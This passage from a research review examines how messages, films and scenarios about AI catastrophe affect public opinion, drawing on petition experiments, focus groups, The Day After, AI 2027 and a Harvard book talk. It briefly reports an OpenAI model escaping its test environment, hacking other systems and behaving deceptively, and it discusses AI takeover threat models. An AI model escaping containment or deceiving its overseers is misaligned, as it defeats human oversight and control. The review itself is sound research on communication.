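Other research confirms that changing minds and prompting action are partly separate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked with an AI system that tried to persuade them to support a real petition. In one study, this made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. Conversations focused on information about the issue changed attitudes more than other approaches did, but they did not produce more signatures. People's intentions can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *When Fear Backfires* reports that frightened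 participants wanted to share more posts about a threat but spent less time and used fewer words when they had to summarise them. The foundation's results have a similar limitation, because participants could say only what they thought would move them.

There is some evidence that plain headlines about extinction help a little to inform the public, without clearly reducing concern about other harms. Campaigners who want petition signatures have some reason to start with jobs or children instead. But a petition about chatbots and children may lead only to age limits, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges, unless campaigners connect it to wider measures such as safety tests before a model's release.

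### Misuse, nuclear war and loss of control

No published experiment from 2026 seems to directly compare messages about misuse, nuclear war and loss of control. The foundation's 2025 test comes closest, and in it the theme of weapons of mass destruction scored higher than existential risk. But that theme did not separate nuclear war from other mass-casualty weapons, and the test had no control group.

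A January 2026 survey suggests that the difference between misuse and loss of control may matter little when people consider penalties. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American voters when an AI company should face major fines. Support was 70% if its system gave instructions to a terrorist, 69% if a system "went rogue" and shut down a power plant, and 70% if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, but 43% if a system gave a student incorrect help with their work.

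Each of these questions specified the harm, so voters did not have to decide how likely it was. That may be why a rogue AI system did as well here as a danger to children, although extinction did much worse than a danger to children in the foundation's test. Another possible reason is that a power cut is far easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the nearest message test from that year, describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to a script as they heard it. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, participants instead heard about a real incident in which an OpenAI model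 escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most had not known of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of future catastrophes no longer struck them as scaremongering.

A real example may well persuade people who distrust AI executives. But Engagious gives no figures, had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the change in reactions. The script also presented catastrophic misuse, people using AI to gain power over others and AI acting alone as a single story, so we can't tell from the reactions which mattered most. In July, participants had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support safety rules.

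A direct comparison would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about misuse, nuclear war, loss of control or an unrelated subject, keeping the length, speaker and proposed remedy the same for each danger. They could then ask about probability, worry and political priorities, offer everyone a real petition to sign, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. If 20% signed after one message and 25% after another, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

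## Detailed scenarios, books and films

A story can change how people picture a catastrophe without changing how likely they think it is. The best evidence comes from dozens of studies that measured the effects of *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. Stories about AI include the online scenario *AI 2027*, which gives dates for its events; the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; and films such as *The Terminator*.

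### The Day After

*The Day After* follows families, doctors and airmen around Kansas City through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Farmers can't plant in the radioactive soil, the wounded overwhelm a hospital, and by the end most of the main characters are dead or dying. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience for the broadcast on 20 November 1983 at about 100 million.

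Both sides of the nuclear debate expected a strong reaction to the broadcast. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties to win recruits, while the publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Members of an anti-nuclear doctors' group cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but hotlines received few calls.

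Fiske (1986) reviewed the research in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. People thought about nuclear war more often after the broadcast, but the effect faded within several weeks. They became more pessimistic about how many people would survive and whether the survivors would have food, shelter and medical care. Some studies also found that people worried more. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on their views about arms control and defence spending. Some people contacted anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

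*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), a careful study, got a different result on likelihood. It surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that estimates of the probability of nuclear war had changed. The change may not have been an increase, since Overpeck mentions a poll in which people thought nuclear war less likely after the film. Many of the changes in the study also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. The publicity, or other news from a tense period of the Cold War, may have affected them.

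National polls show no jump in judged likelihood. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged the results of many polls and found that about 40% of Americans considered nuclear war likely or inevitable in 1982 and 39% in 1983. The averages mix questions with different wordings and time limits, so they could easily hide a small effect. Worry is easier to follow, because one pollster repeated the same question:

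| When people answered | Worried "a lot" about nuclear war |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | 51% |
| September 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner | 59% |
| December 1983, after *The Day After* | 60% |

Worry rose by eight points between June and September, but by only one between September and December. The film may have had more effect on how prominent the issue was in people's minds than on how much they worried about it. In a poll that December, 18% named nuclear war or a related issue as the country's top concern, twice the average for the year, though 52% named the economy or jobs.

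The film may even have helped Ronald Reagan, whose policies its director wanted to discredit. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) ran national telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views on weapons and nuclear war stayed much the same, but support for Reagan rose. One possible reason is that his secretary of state appeared on the same channel straight after the film and argued that American policy existed to prevent such a war.

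Although the film was vivid, it barely changed how likely people thought nuclear war was. This may be because it showed the results of a nuclear war in detail but little of the causes. The film-makers refused to blame the Soviet Union and cut a reference to American missiles in Europe. In the Poland experiment, by contrast, forecasters gave a diplomatic break a higher probability when they read about an event that could cause it. Another possible reason is that many Americans already expected nuclear war. In one Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetimes at one in three.

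*The Day After* also gave viewers little reason to think they could prevent a war. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that citizens could help prevent it. The film made people think about nuclear war more, but Schofield and Pavelchak found that their confidence in their own influence fell. Even so, people were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Fiske, however, found little sign of political action.

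Surveys can't measure a film's effect on one powerful viewer. Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed", and Powell believes the film contributed to Reagan's later willingness to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe.

### AI 2027

Unlike *The Day After*, *AI 2027* is mostly about how a catastrophe might come about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while competing with a Chinese company, DeepCent. AI systems then design ever more capable successors. In one ending, the AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

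The AI 2027 scenario is divided into dated sections and gives specific estimates, such as how much computing power China has and how well OpenBrain protects its models from thieves. It also describes the private suspicions of an American president. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it "undeniably vivid", compares some passages to a thriller, and notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it.

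Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario, hoped that including so much detail would make readers disagree strongly enough to write scenarios of their own. Lunt did roughly that in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, calling the predictions "way off" and publishing a rival set. Detail also makes a forecast easier to check. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo describes the method as writing a concrete account of the future, waiting, and then measuring how closely events have kept pace with it.

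By that measure, reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The authors thought their section on coding automation in early 2026 was very accurate. Their section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as they had predicted. Their biggest error was about how much AI would matter to the public. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although they suspected it was a poor measure. A commenter on *My AI Predictions for 2027* pointed out that the scenario could be right about very fast progress and wrong about most details, so a critic who predicts that the details will be wrong hasn't shown much.

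The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows three estimates for the arrival of superhuman coding moving later during 2025, then two of them moving earlier in early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

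These dates depend heavily on judgement. In the group's simplest model, the extra speed that AI gives programmers doubles at regular intervals until they are 20 times as fast as they would be without it. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast and that the extra speed doubled every five months. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. A METR study had found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 would add about a year to the forecast.

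Press coverage of the revisions made the original date seem firmer than it was. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, suggests that Kokotajlo had postponed a date for human extinction. The article explains that the new forecast gave no such date, and quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes 2027 as a "central estimate" that many people had mistaken for a certainty, but by Kokotajlo's account even "central estimate" was too strong. The single year in the scenario's title probably encouraged the mistake.

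The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, and Scott Alexander calls it a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario's detail lets readers look for gaps in the plan. One reader objected, for example, that it leaves out the possibility that the American government might take over the AI companies.

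### How likely is a ten-step story?

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each likely and may not notice that the whole scenario is unlikely.

The 11% matters to anyone who treats the story as a forecast, such as a government that prepares only for that sequence of events. It is a poor estimate of the overall danger, partly because the catastrophe may not require every step. If six of the ten steps are details such as which company is ahead, and don't affect the other four, the chance that those four all happen is about 41% (0.8⁴).

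A defender of the scenario can also reply that it illustrates only one of many routes to an AI catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe by another route if this story doesn't come true. The total chance is then about 29% (0.11 + 0.89 × 0.20), compared with 11% for the story alone.

This reply works only if the other routes don't depend on the same doubtful step. Every route to an AI takeover requires AI systems capable of overpowering people. A sceptic who puts the chance of that at 5% can't consistently put the chance of a takeover above 5%, however many stories there are. Doubting a step that every route shares is a much stronger objection than multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story.

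A critic can make almost any story look very unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. If each of 30 steps has an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of about 0.1%. But smaller steps should usually be more likely. Splitting an 80% step into two equally likely ones gives each a chance of about 89% and leaves the probability of the whole story unchanged.

The calculation also changes as events unfold. If the first three of the ten steps have already happened, the chance that the remaining seven all happen is 21% (0.8⁷), almost twice the original figure. Scenarios with dates make this easier to notice.

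### A book talk at Harvard

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Soares summarised the argument at Harvard University in a talk of about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

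Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely without interference. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The gap comes from the answer options. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each one, so the median could only jump from 50% (for 40–60%) to 70% (for 60–80%). Suppose five people answer 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%. If one of those at 50% moves to 70%, the median rises by 20 points but the mean by only four. Most of the Harvard attendees didn't change their answers, so the mean gives a better idea of the typical change.

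Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers may have been hearing strong arguments that the experts already knew, and may also have been more willing to defer to the speaker.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is weak evidence about how the book would affect the general public. The attendees had chosen to come, and their median estimate was already 50% before the talk. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question, though they were not told to assume little interference. About 180 people attended the event, so the comparison leaves out roughly half of them.

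The study also had no control group. Estimates rose far more often than they fell, whereas random changes of mind would have produced about as many falls as rises, so something about the event probably raised the estimates. It could have been the arguments or a wish to agree with the speaker. Soares, who wrote the study with Kestin, had also co-written the book and given the talk. Soares and Kestin acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure, though the answers were anonymous.

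The lecture raised its audience's estimates of how likely a catastrophe was, but most studies of *The Day After* found no such effect. This may be partly because the lecture explained why a catastrophe might happen, while the film mostly showed what one would be like. However, the lecture's 89 volunteers were very different from the film's 100 million television viewers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

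### Do films make AI takeover seem like fiction?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI, but that their heroes and killer robots may make the danger seem fictional. It also predicts that people will dismiss the rapid progress in *AI 2027* as unrealistic. The paper's message test didn't examine films or long scenarios, so both claims are still conjectures.

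Survey answers support the first worry only to a limited extent. Very few of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction told Rethink Priorities that the fear came from science fiction, though people may not recognise how films have influenced them. Elsey and Moss also suspected that some people leave AI off a list of extinction risks because they fear looking silly, and films about killer robots could be one reason for this.

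There is also reason to doubt that films have made an AI takeover come readily to mind. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, yet 40 years later few British adults named AI when Elsey and Moss asked them for likely causes of extinction. People may be able to picture a machine uprising and still not think of it when asked about real dangers.

*The Day After* could remind viewers of something real, an advantage that AI films lack. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* points out that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The paper also credits the film with changing public opinion on nuclear weapons, but studies from the time mostly found no such change.

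Real incidents could eventually give stories about AI a similar basis in experience. In the Engagious focus groups, people took talk of catastrophe more seriously after hearing how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. Such an incident also illustrates the experts' threat model better than *The Terminator* does. Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, but the film explains little about how its makers trained it or why their safeguards failed. A viewer can reasonably find Skynet absurd without considering whether training could give a real AI system aims nobody intended.
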